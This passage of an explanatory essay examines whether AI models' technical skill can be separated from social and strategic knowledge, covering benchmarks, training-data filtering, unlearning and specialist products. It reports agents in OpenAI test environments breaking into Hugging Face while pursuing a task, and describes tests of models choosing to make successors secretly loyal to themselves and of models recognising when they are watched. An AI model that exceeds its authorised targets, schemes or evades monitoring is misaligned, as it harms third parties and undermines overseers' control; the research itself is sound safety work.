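| Task | OPT (175 billion parameters) | BLOOM (176 billion) | Galactica (120 billion) |
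|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising what a request is for | 79.2% | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| Understanding an indirect yes or no | 49.6% | 53.7% | 69.9% |
| Spotting irony | 49.5% | 63.6% | 59.6% |
| Spotting dark humour | 48.8% | 51.3% | 46.3% |
| Judging whether an act is morally permissible | 54.4% | 57.0% | 49.7% |
| Inferring how two characters are related | 35.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |
| Average | 52.8% | 57.2% | 56.8% |

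Galactica was about as good as BLOOM and somewhat better than OPT, so training on scientific papers did not make it noticeably worse at understanding people than general models of 2022. But those models did poorly too. The four tasks from indirect answers to moral judgment are choices between two options, where guessing gets about half right, and most of the scores are close to that. The results therefore don't show that Galactica was socially competent.

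Galactica could have learned about people from several sources. About 5% of its text was Wikipedia, and its papers included 21 million medical abstracts. Taylor and colleagues also mixed in a small number of worked tasks, and say they didn't separate the effect of these tasks from that of the scientific text.

A test of stereotypes provides more direct evidence that Galactica picked up social attitudes. The test has 1,508 pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and an unbiased model would prefer the stereotyped one half the time. Galactica preferred it 60.5% of the time, and OPT, which was trained partly on Reddit, preferred it 69.5% of the time. Galactica absorbed fewer stereotypes than OPT, but it still learned which prejudices people tend to hold.

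Models seem to learn less about people from code than from papers. DeepSeek's first coding model, trained from scratch, scored far above chance on HellaSwag's questions about everyday scenes but only about 12 points above it on MMLU's exam questions. Its training data wasn't purely code, however, and neither test measures social skill.

Code may also teach skills that are useful elsewhere. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) compared two models with 2.6 billion parameters, one trained on ordinary text and the other on a mixture of text and code. The second did better on most reasoning tasks, although most of the tasks had nothing to do with code. But its training data also included plenty of text, so the comparison can't show what a model would learn about people from code alone.

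### Theorem provers

Formal theorem provers write mathematical proofs that a computer can check line by line. The proofs don't mention people, but many provers are built from general language models, so they may not be examples of technical skill on its own. DeepSeek, for example, made its prover by fine-tuning DeepSeekMath, whose own parameters trace back to a general model.

Goedel Prover began as a pretrained language model. It lost some of its ability to use software tools, but a little extra training restored much of what it had lost. A prover of this kind may therefore still know about people, even if it only writes proofs. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof also begins with a pretrained language model, which it combines with AlphaZero's learning method.

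AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, combines a language model with a program that makes logical deductions. Google DeepMind trained the language model from scratch on about 100 million computer-generated geometry problems and proofs. The combined system solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The model is built like other language models, but the language it learned has words for points, lines and circles and none for people.

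### Where the line falls

These cases suggest that the training data determines whether a system has technical skill without strategic competence. Systems that learned from games, grids, molecules, DNA or computer-generated proofs have only technical skill. Systems that learned from large amounts of human writing seldom show such a clear split, even when the writing was technical. A likely reason is that people write for other people. Unlike a protein sequence, a chemistry paper not only reports a reaction but also responds to rival claims and explains why the result matters.

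An exception would be a model that trained on a great deal of human text, became technically strong and still knew almost nothing about people. Two models partly fit this description. Qwen3-4B is much better at science questions than at hidden-role games, but it has some theory of mind. The trial version of Qwen's coding specialist trained only on code, but it kept most of its common sense. Both models are also small. The line is therefore not sharp, but neither model is a clear exception.

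The non-language systems show that strategic and technical competence don't have to come together, at least in those systems' own fields. They don't show this for technical work in general, because each answers only one kind of question. AlphaZero needs a game with exact rules, so that it can play millions of times with a definite result each time. AlphaFold 3 needs an archive of structures that people have already measured. The Tiny Recursive Model can give only one answer to each puzzle, even where several would be right.

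Running a research project is a different kind of work. In the fluorescent protein project, ESM3 proposed sequences, while people chose the goal, made the proteins, measured how brightly they glowed and decided to pursue a dim one. None of the systems trained without human text has done that work. Much of what a researcher needs to know, such as which methods failed and which questions are worth asking, is available mainly in writing. Ngo's argument about chief executives also applies here, because it would be hard to collect enough examples of whole research projects to train a system on those alone.

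A developer could still combine systems instead of building one that does everything. A general language model could choose the question, send a sequence to AlphaFold 3 and interpret the result, much as Carlsmith's automated company divides its planning among several programs. The combination would have both strategic and technical competence, although AlphaFold 3 itself would still have no knowledge of people.

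## Can training leave out one kind of knowledge and keep the other?

Evo 2 has no knowledge of people because its training data did not cover them. If training data determines what a model learns, a developer should be able to keep a language model from learning a subject by leaving it out of the training text. The direct test is to train two models that differ only in whether their training text covers that subject.

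This test is more informative than any comparison of finished models, which differ in too many ways. The two models in a matched pair have the same size and training method, so if one does worse at chemistry but equally well at negotiation, the missing text is the likely cause.

Researchers have to replace the text they take out, because a model trained on less text is usually worse at everything. They either add documents from a larger pool or train the model twice on some of the documents they kept.

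### Removing a technical subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to train models that lack knowledge related to biological weapons. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. To build a filter for the training text, the team had another language model read 24,453 documents on dual-use biology and list their key terms, such as "pathogen". About 92% of the training documents passed the filter because they contained fewer than two of these terms.

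The stricter version of the filter removed everything else, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training text. The looser version removed the same documents from the main text, but in the final phase of training, which used 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text, a small classifier checked the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. This reduced the share of documents removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model did.

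O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model got 50% on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing gets 25%. But always choosing the longest answer gets 46%, so a model can score almost as high without knowing any biology. The researchers built two harder versions of the test. One dropped every question that other models could answer from the options alone. The other measured the probability the model gave each answer separately, without showing it the options together. On this second version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

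The researchers found no loss on 53 MMLU subjects outside biology, on physical common sense, on reading comprehension or on HellaSwag's everyday scenes. So a model can lack knowledge of dual-use biology and still learn law, history and common sense about people just as well.

Anthropic researchers got a weaker result when they removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to score every document for harmfulness, dropped those above a threshold, and trained pairs of models from scratch. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on general exams, prose and code didn't fall significantly, while the mathematics scores were too noisy to interpret.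 These models, which the team describes only as medium-sized, knew little about weapons even without filtering, so the experiment couldn't have shown a large drop.

In a trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet separated harmful documents from harmless ones better than the other candidate filters. But when Chen and colleagues used it as a second check on a smaller classifier's decisions, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the trial documents, which a language model had written, were too unlike real web pages.

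#### Filtering words instead of documents

Dangerous facts often appear in documents about something else. For example, the training text used in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) includes an article about growing vegetables in water that mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in passing. A filter that works on whole documents has to keep those words or lose the article. Rathi and Radford instead marked individual tokens, aiming to remove medicine and keep biology. This is a demanding test because the two subjects are so close.

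In ordinary training, a model tries to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Rathi and Radford left the medical tokens out of the sum:

$$L = -\sum_i m_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and $m_i$ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.25. Their losses are 0.69, 4.61 and 1.39, so the second token accounts for most of the total. If that token is medical, the loss drops from 6.69 to 2.08, and training no longer gives the model any reason to predict it better. In a stricter version, Rathi and Radford also replaced each medical token with a placeholder so that the model never saw it.

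The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams. They did slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology and no worse on the other sciences or on non-science subjects. When asked common health questions, they wrote fluent nonsense, such as that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria".

The largest model trained on placeholders predicted medical text as badly as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For filtering whole documents, the factor was about 30. The two models' losses differ by much less than these factors do. If each doubling of computing power lowers the loss by 5%, a factor of 7,000 is nearly 13 doublings and would make the loss about 1.9 times as high, while a factor of 30 is nearly five doublings and would make it about 1.3 times as high.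 Filtering tokens is still clearly better, because at every threshold Rathi and Radford tried, it removed as much medical knowledge as document filtering did and less knowledge of biology.

The losses in these three studies fit Thomson's account of partly shared elements better than the idea of a single ability. Performance drops most in the removed subject, slightly in its nearest neighbour, and not measurably in distant subjects. But each team removed only a small part of technical knowledge, and the models were still trained on programming, mathematics and most of science. The experiments therefore show that training can separate technical fields from each other and from general knowledge, but not what a model with strategic competence and no technical competence would be like.

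### Confining a subject to part of the network

A developer can also let the model read everything but control where in the network it stores its knowledge of a subject, then delete that part. *Gradient Routing* (2024) tested an early version of this method on a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Training on 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", could change only 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Restricting these 20 tokens was enough to confine much of the subject to those units. After the researchers deleted the units and retrained the model on some virology text, its loss was 0.182 higher than before on text about dual-use biology and only 0.032 higher on general educational text.

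In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) refined the method and tried to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer, and treated three kinds of text differently.

| Text | Share of training text | What the training changed |
|---|---|---|
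| Articles labelled as biology | 3.7% | Only the reserved parts |
| A random tenth of the other articles | About 10% | Only the rest of the network, with the reserved parts switched off |
| All other articles | About 87% | The whole network |

In the second row, the model learns to work without the reserved parts. Labelling mistakes do damage in the third row, because many articles on medicine or farming contain biology. The method tolerates such mistakes because, once the reserved parts hold most of the biology, an unlabelled passage about cells changes them more than it changes the rest of the network. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how much each kind of text changed each part of the network.

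In a separate experiment, they measured how much still leaked by training a model on stories in English and Spanish and trying to confine the Spanish to reserved parts of the network. They left a fifth of the Spanish, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parts, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, so about 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. The leak was smaller in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

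On Wikipedia, this method removed more biology than filtering did at any given level of general ability. It made training on general knowledge about 5% less efficient, but a single training run yields two models, one with biology and one without.

This result matters for the dispute between Epoch's deep and contingent readings. Han and colleagues found that ordinary training already puts some kinds of reasoning in partly different neurons. Shilov and colleagues deliberately made a subject separable when ordinary training would have mixed it with everything else, so at this scale developers can do the same if they accept the drawbacks.

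#### Removing knowledge after training

Developers would prefer to remove knowledge from a finished model, because training a new one is expensive. The usual method, unlearning, fine-tunes the model to scramble its internal activity when it processes text about the unwanted subject and leave it unchanged otherwise. This works well until somebody trains the model again. Shilov and colleagues found that a leading unlearning method lost its effect after 50 steps of training on text that was half biology, whereas undoing their own method or strict filtering took 350 steps. O'Brien and colleagues found that even training on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology quickly restored what unlearning had suppressed, while their filtered models still resisted relearning after 10,000 steps on dual-use biology. Unlearning seems mostly to block access to knowledge that stays in the network, much as specialising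 hid Goedel Prover's ability to use tools. Unlike filtering, though, unlearning can stop a model from using a dangerous fact that a user supplies.

### Removing what a model has read about AI

The clearest experiment on strategic competence removes one part of it, knowledge about AI systems. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether reading many stories and warnings about AI behaving badly makes models behave worse. They used the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* as their baseline, so both projects filtered the same training text and used models of the same size. O'Brien and colleagues removed 8.4% of the text because it concerned dangerous biology, and Tice and colleagues removed 9.3% because it discussed AI or described intelligent machines negatively.

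After identical fine-tuning, the two models scored as follows.

| Test | What it measures | Unfiltered | Without text about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam knowledge | 53% | 53% |
| ARC Easy | School science | 85% | 83% |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | 35% | 35% |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 66% | 65% |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 62% | 61% |
| PopQA | Recall of facts | 11% | 10% |
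| CUTE | Spelling and letters | 33% | 28% |
| Average | | 49% | 48% |

Technical scores hardly changed. The five-point fall on CUTE may be chance, since the team could afford only one run of each model.

It is much less clear that the filtered model lost any strategic competence, because Tice and colleagues tested what the models chose to do. Each of their 4,174 questions offered two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Before fine-tuning, the unfiltered model picked the bad option on 45% of the questions drawn from articles on AI safety, and the filtered model on 31%.

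A drop like that is weak evidence that the filtered model knows less about what an AI might gain by deceiving people, because bad choices are a poor measure of how much a model knows. Tice and colleagues also trained a model on the full text plus a small amount (about 1%) of invented documents in which AI systems behave well. That model picked the bad option only 9% of the time, although it had read more about AI than any of the others. The filter also deliberately kept basic facts about AI, and later fine-tuning put the model in the role of an assistant.

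A more targeted experiment would remove the information a model needs to recognise a test or hide from its operators. Tice and colleagues point to text about how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help a model tell when it is being watched. Rathi and Radford suggest removing information about honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, and Chen and colleagues suggest removing papers that describe how an AI could deceive or sabotage. All three teams offer these as ideas for later work. The proposals depend on models being able to act on facts they have only read, which Berglund and colleagues demonstrated.

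#### Why removing knowledge of people is harder

Developers have a reason to filter information about weapons out of training data. Anthropic's safety policy commits it to limiting the spread of such information, and few legitimate customers would miss it. By contrast, customers would notice at once if an assistant didn't understand people.

Weapons knowledge is also easier to define and measure than persuasion. O'Brien and colleagues could use the WMDP benchmark, which cost more than $200,000 to make, both to build their filter and to test the result. Anyone trying to remove persuasion would first have to decide which sentences teach it.

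The largest obstacle is probably that knowledge of people is spread throughout the training text. O'Brien and colleagues noticed that filtering out toxic text, unlike filtering out biology, sometimes leaves models easier to provoke into bad behaviour. They suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, such as how a virus spreads, and fails on general tendencies that a model can pick up from almost anything. Much social skill looks more like those tendencies. A model can learn from novels, court cases, product reviews and programmers' arguments in a code archive that people resent being ignored.

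Removing text about people would therefore mean removing most text. Shilov and colleagues sort Wikipedia into culture, geography, history and society, and science, so one could repeat their experiment and confine culture and society. That would remove biographies and articles about wars but leave the scientific articles, and Galactica picked up social attitudes even from those.

### Models that stop at 1930

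A model trained only on old text needs no filter, because nobody had written about language models by 1930. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the training text was 260 billion tokens from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. Talkie's output describes a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships and penny novels.

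The cut-off date removes a lot of dangerous knowledge too. German chemists discovered the first nerve agent in 1936, and nuclear fission followed in 1938. But Talkie may well have read about mustard gas, which armies used in the First World War.

The model has some idea of manners. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) reports that when asked how a gentleman should call on a lady, it gave the proper hours and said that he should leave his card and take none of hers. This is weaker evidence of social knowledge from old text than it seems, because some of the model's manners may come from later training. According to talkie-lm's download page, *talkie 13b*, the developers fine-tuned the chat version on examples from etiquette and letter-writing manuals, then trained it further with a language model judging its answers. A modern judge could also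 have passed on modern expectations.

The contrast is sharper in programming. Talkie can write one-line programs, but Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* quotes the developers as saying that it has a long way to go before this ability is notable. There were no programming languages in 1930, so it is surprising that Talkie can write any code. It presumably copies the pattern from examples in the prompt, which would be a small case of general skill carrying over to a new technical field. Its weakness at programming is to be expected if most technical skill has to come from technical text.

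The experiment is imperfect because some modern text got into the training data. Talkie learned, for instance, that Roosevelt was president from 1933 to 1937. It also learned plenty of science from its journals and patents, so it has the technical knowledge of 1930 rather than none. It has some knowledge of artificial minds too, since Karel Čapek's play about robots had reached London and New York in the early 1920s.

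The most useful part of the project may be a second model, which the developers trained with the same design and the same amount of computing power as talkie but without the cut-off date, so that researchers can compare the two. If talkie followed false-belief stories as well as the second model did but knew much less about what a safety test is, its training would have kept an understanding of people and left out much of the understanding of its own situation, although both count as strategic competence. The stories would have to avoid technology newer than the cut-off date, such as telephones that show who is calling.

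### Leaks, size and skills

Every filter misses some of what it is meant to remove. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, trained on English documents, picked up some French from phrases quoted in them. According to Shilov and colleagues, one setting of O'Brien's biology classifier caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous, and it removed over 8% of the data. If those rates held throughout a collection of a million documents, a filter that removed 80,000 of them would catch about 35,000 hazardous documents, lose about 45,000 harmless ones, and miss about 700 hazardous ones.

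*DETER* (2026) argues that labelling mistakes are only part of the problem, because some text teaches both useful abilities and the unwanted subject. Filtering more aggressively then removes more of both. The paper proposes interrupting ordinary training at regular intervals with short bursts that suppress what the model has learned from the target documents. Rathi and Radford are more optimistic about aggressive filtering. In their experiments, it hurt performance on every subject, but larger models recovered much of the wanted knowledge from the remaining text.

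All these experiments used small models. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours on an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, to train one model with 6.9 billion parameters, which helps explain why nobody in this group has run such an experiment on a model near the frontier. The evidence on what would happen there is mixed. Rathi and Radford found that filtering grew more effective as their models grew, but their largest had 1.8 billion parameters, and they warn that the trend could reverse if very large models learn a dangerous subject from the few passages a filter misses. It is also probably easier to make a weak model ignorant than a strong one, and the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* got half the WMDP biology questions right, against 88% for the best models.

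A more basic difficulty is that filtering can remove facts from a model without removing related skills. O'Brien and colleagues asked their models 1,000 questions about dual-use biology and gave them a research abstract containing the answer to each one. The filtered models did well because they could read a biology paper and use what it said, even though they had never learned the facts. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could tell medical words from other words nearly as well as the unfiltered model could, despite knowing almost no medicine. A filtered model with a search engine could look up much of what it had missed, so filtering protects best where the information is hard to find or the model has no tools.

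The same difficulty would limit any attempt to keep a model ignorant of its own situation. A developer could remove every document about safety tests and then give the model the kind of reward-based training during which o3 began to mention tests more often. Having never read about graders, the model might take longer to begin reasoning about them, but training would still reward it for working out what graders score highly.

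## Do developers build generalists or specialists?

The filtering experiments suggest that a developer could train a language model to know some subjects and not others. But the leading developers have mostly trained one general model and sold it under several names, so a product with a specialist's name may contain the same model as the general product. Specialist models still exist, and extra training clearly helps in a few fields.

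### Generalists against specialists

The best-documented comparison of generalists and specialists is in competitive programming. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), school students write programs that have to pass hidden tests within limits on time and memory. OpenAI entered the 2024 contest with o1-ioi, a version of its reasoning model o1 trained further on programming problems. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each part of each problem, and a procedure that people had designed for the contest sorted them and chose which to submit. It scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. It reached 362, enough for a gold medal, only when OpenAI relaxed the limit of 50 submissions per problem.

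OpenAI later gave the same six problems to o3, without any procedure designed for the contest. As *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes, o3 wrote only 1,000 programs per problem, used a much simpler rule to choose between them, kept to 50 submissions, and scored 396. In training, o3 had learned some of the methods that people had built by hand for o1-ioi. For example, it would write a slow program that tried every possibility and use its answers to check those of a faster program.

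This comparison shows that a better generalist overtook a specialist within months. It doesn't isolate the effect of specialising, because o3 was also a newer and stronger model, and a specialised o3 might have done better still. Weaker models still gain from help. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) got gold-medal results on the 2025 problems from gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight general model. Their method generates many programs, groups those that behave alike, ranks the groups, and submits programs from the groups in turn. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) adds specialised training, first on model-written worked solutions and then with rewards for programs that run correctly.

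Specialist and general models were compared earlier in medicine and finance, though those models are now old. Google fine-tuned Med-PaLM 2 for medicine, and in 2023 it scored 86.5% on a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Later that year, Microsoft researchers got 90.2% on the same questions from GPT-4 without any medical fine-tuning. They did this with elaborate prompting, which involved showing GPT-4 similar solved questions, having it reason step by step, and taking a vote over several attempts with the answer options in different orders.

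Bloomberg trained its financial model from scratch, using financial documents for about half of the text. The model correctly answered about 43% of test questions about company reports, compared with about 76% for GPT-4. GPT-4 was probably much larger, so the gap reflects the two companies' budgets more than the value of financial text.

Google DeepMind's specialist systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 of 42 points on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of gold. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, whereas students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

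A year later, Deep Think, a version of Google's general Gemini model, scored 35 points on the 2025 problems. It read them in English and finished within the contest's time limit. OpenAI claimed the same score for an unreleased general reasoning model. But Deep Think wasn't a pure generalist, because Google DeepMind had trained it on theorem-proving data and given it a collection of good solutions and some tips for olympiad problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that a model the company also sells for office work scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

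General models have started to compete with specialised protein models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), its latest general models matched or beat specialised ones on most of its computer tests of protein work, using only reasoning and code. They were still clearly weak at predicting a protein's complete structure, which is AlphaFold 3's main job. In laboratory tests, proteins based on a general model's designs showed signs of attaching to all five targets, but specialised models had helped to supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test.

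OpenAI is describing its own products, so the comparison needs independent checking, but its explanation of why a general model is convenient is plausible. A specialised protein model accepts only certain kinds of input, and adding a new kind means changing its software or retraining it. A scientist who knows which two atoms form a bond can state that in a prompt to a general model. If scientists switch for this reason, more technical work will move from systems that contain no information about people to systems that contain a lot.

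#### How much does specialising add?

These contests mostly compare an older specialist with a newer generalist. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind series for biology and drug development allows a better comparison, because the company has published the effects of both adding specialist training and moving to a newer general model. GPT-Rosalind-5.5, from June 2026, is the general GPT-5.5 with further training on biology. Its successor, GPT-Rosalind-6, uses the same parameters as GPT-6 Astra, with no extra training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). The gains in the first column come from OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* (2026).

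| Test | Adding biology training (GPT-5.5 to GPT-Rosalind-5.5) | Moving to a newer general model (GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to GPT-Rosalind-6) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | 25.1% to 27.5% | 28.9% to 49.6% |
| Analysing genetic data | 20.4% to 21.6% | 16.7% to 37.7% |

Further training added one or two points, and the next general model added about 20. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 has different scores in the two columns, probably because OpenAI ran the tests with different settings, but the difference between the gains is far too large for that to matter. The specialist did better on help with laboratory protocols, scoring 63.2% against GPT-5.5's 55.8%, and used fewer words of reasoning.

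The table shows that OpenAI found a general model good enough to replace the separate one it had once made for biology. It doesn't show that biology data is useless. OpenAI may have trained Astra on plenty of it, in which case part of the specialist's training went into the generalist.

### What the products are

To make a product for one technical field, a developer can train its general model further, remove some of its safeguards, or give it extra tools. Only further training changes what the model itself knows. By November 2026, the main products for coding, cybersecurity and life science included examples of all three approaches.

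| Product | Field | Main difference from the general model |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | Coding | Tools |
| ChatGPT for Healthcare | Medicine | Tools |
| Daybreak Blue | Cybersecurity | Fewer safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Cybersecurity, life science | Fewer safeguards |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | Life science | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Life science | Further training, fewer refusals |
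| GPT-6 Cyber | Cybersecurity | Further training, fewer refusals |

#### Added tools

Codex used to be OpenAI's clearest example of a specialist. In late 2025, Epoch AI named it and the code editor Cursor's Tab model as two of the few prominent exceptions in a market of general-purpose models. GPT-5.3-Codex was still a separate model in February 2026. But when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it put its general flagship into Codex and presented improvements to the surrounding software, which lets the model run programs and operate a computer. OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, from November 2026, likewise describes plugins and agents that work across hospitals' software, along with better clinical answers.

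Even the biology products depend partly on tools. OpenAI made two plugins for GPT-Rosalind that find evidence and analyse genetic data. It then opened them to every Codex user, so a customer who can't get the biology model can still use the plugins with a general one.

#### Different safeguards

Anthropic sells its strongest model under two names, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with safeguards lifted in some areas for Mythos. When somebody asks Fable 5 about certain topics, including some in cybersecurity, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happens in less than 5% of sessions on average. Birchler's *Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are here* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the 5.1 versions, from September, are also one model.

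Anyone who pays for a suitable plan can use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 is open only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted through separate programmes for cybersecurity and life science. Mythos 5.1 is therefore a single general model that serves two specialist markets. According to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 & Mythos 5.1*, nearly half of the proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed to attach to 12 targets did so, compared with the usual 10% to 15% in the field. Outside laboratories checked the results.

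OpenAI's Daybreak programme offers both a general and a specialist model to people who defend computer systems. When the programme expanded in August, Daybreak Blue gave defenders the general GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber safeguards, and Daybreak Red gave them GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained further on tasks such as finding unknown flaws (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026).

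GPT-Rosalind-6 shows how little a change in safeguards has to do with knowledge. OpenAI tested it on questions about the practical know-how behind biological weapons. Infobae gives these results:

| | Refused | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | 9.4% | 78.3% |

GPT-Rosalind-6, the biology model, scores 15 points higher than Astra, but the two have the same parameters. Astra answered about 71% of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 about 91%, and they were right on roughly 89% and 86% of those, respectively. (These accuracy figures are approximate because the score uses each model's most common answer over 32 attempts.) Counting refusals as wrong therefore makes a general model look as if it lacks dual-use knowledge. To guard against this, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct. GPT-Rosalind-6 gets 85% on that score,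 above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of high capability.

#### Further training

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and GPT-6 Cyber are real specialists because their developer changed what they know, but neither is narrow. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that the model's capabilities outside biology are comparable to those of GPT-5.5, and gives this as the reason for not publishing scores there. If that is right, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 knows about as much about people as GPT-5.5 does, though OpenAI has not shown this.

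The system card also shows how narrow the extra training was. OpenAI didn't train GPT-Rosalind-5.5 specifically on virology, and it did worse than GPT-5.5 on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. It also fell well short of OpenAI's standard for designing DNA, which was to beat a simple, freely available program 80% of the time.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra, for security research and released it to a few vetted customers on 5 November 2026. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), it found 40.3% of the flaws in a test of attacks on websites, compared with 32% for Astra. That is a larger gain than biology training brought in most tests. Two other results are less informative. GPT-6 Cyber wrote working attacks for 948 flaws in Linux, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol is an older model. GPT-6 Cyber completed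 95% of a set of remote attacks and Astra completed none, but Astra refused every task.

### Why one model suits the developers

A general model's training text is cheap per word because people had already written most of it for other reasons. Specialist material is expensive because experts have to write it. For one of its biology tests, OpenAI had scientists with doctorates write out procedures they had personally used in the laboratory, alter them, and introduce realistic mistakes. This produced 156 questions, three for each of 52 procedures. A training set needs far more examples than a test. It is much cheaper to have a model learn to read, reason and follow instructions from ordinary text, and to pay experts only for what ordinary text doesn't teach.

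Training is also a fixed cost, which a developer can spread over every customer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a strong model costs $1 billion to train and customers in ten fields want one. Training ten models separately would cost $10 billion. Training one general model, then spending $20 million on extra training for each field, would cost $1.2 billion, or $120 million per field. The saving grows with the cost of the general model, so training a specialist from scratch makes more sense when the model is small.

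Even $20 million has to earn its money back before the next general model arrives. If extra training brings in an additional $v$ a month, costs $c$, and keeps its advantage for $T$ months, it pays only when

$$vT > c.$$

An advantage worth $5 million a month would have to last more than four months. Lately these advantages have been short. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on 3 June 2026 and replaced the model on 30 October. It introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber in August and GPT-6 Cyber less than three months later. In the GPT-6.2 system card, published on 17 November, OpenAI called its new general models the most capable it had released for cybersecurity tasks (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). If "released" includes GPT-6 Cyber, a general model overtook the specialist in 12 days, but OpenAI may have meant only publicly available models.

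Specialising can still be worthwhile with a shorter lead time, because OpenAI can reuse the same data and practice tasks to train the next general model. The company then pays for the material once, and the general model gains the specialist's skills.

Customers also want technical agents that can deal with people. OpenAI's announcement of Astra advertises it for mathematics, cybersecurity and science, but also for filling in forms, updating customer records, and drafting summaries in email. OpenAI says Astra understands what users intend much better than earlier models did. One of the six areas in OpenAI's test for biology models is "translation and communication". A scientist who delegates a week's work to an agent needs it to interpret a vague request, ask for clarification when necessary, and explain the result to colleagues who weren't involved.

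A developer that wants a safer hacking model has a reason to give it more strategic competence. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into the company Hugging Face while pursuing a task. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained the new model to stay within the targets that a researcher has authorised, and drew on the incident for its safety test. In OpenAI's tests without a special prompt, GPT-6 Cyber avoided attacking anything outside those targets 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for its predecessor. To stay within its targets, a model has to understand its own situation and work out what somebody has permitted, which is partly a question about people.

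This supports Carlsmith's view that people will pay for strategic awareness because it is useful. Pretraining on chemistry and novels may have given models technical and strategic competence together, but by 2026 developers were deliberately improving both, so pretraining was no longer the only reason the two came together.

### What favours specialists

Small specialists can be cheaper and faster to run. Cursor's Tab suggests a programmer's next change as they type, so it has to respond almost at once, and a model large enough to also cover subjects like diplomacy would be slower. For most other work, though, developers now offer small generalists. OpenAI advertises GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly as intelligent as Astra in coding, computer use and professional work, at one-fifth of the price per word. A customer who wants a cheap model for programming can therefore buy one that also writes letters,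 and has little reason to look for a specialist.

Field-specific practice has a stronger effect, especially where a computer can mark the work. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests or whether an attack breaks into a simulated machine, so a model can practise millions of times without a person looking at the results. There is no similarly reliable way to mark how well a model comforts a friend or wins over a hostile committee. This may explain why further training brought GPT-6 Cyber a clear gain. If developers put more and more effort into tasks that computers can mark, technical skill could pull ahead of social skill, as Wang and colleagues suspect it already has in the leading models.

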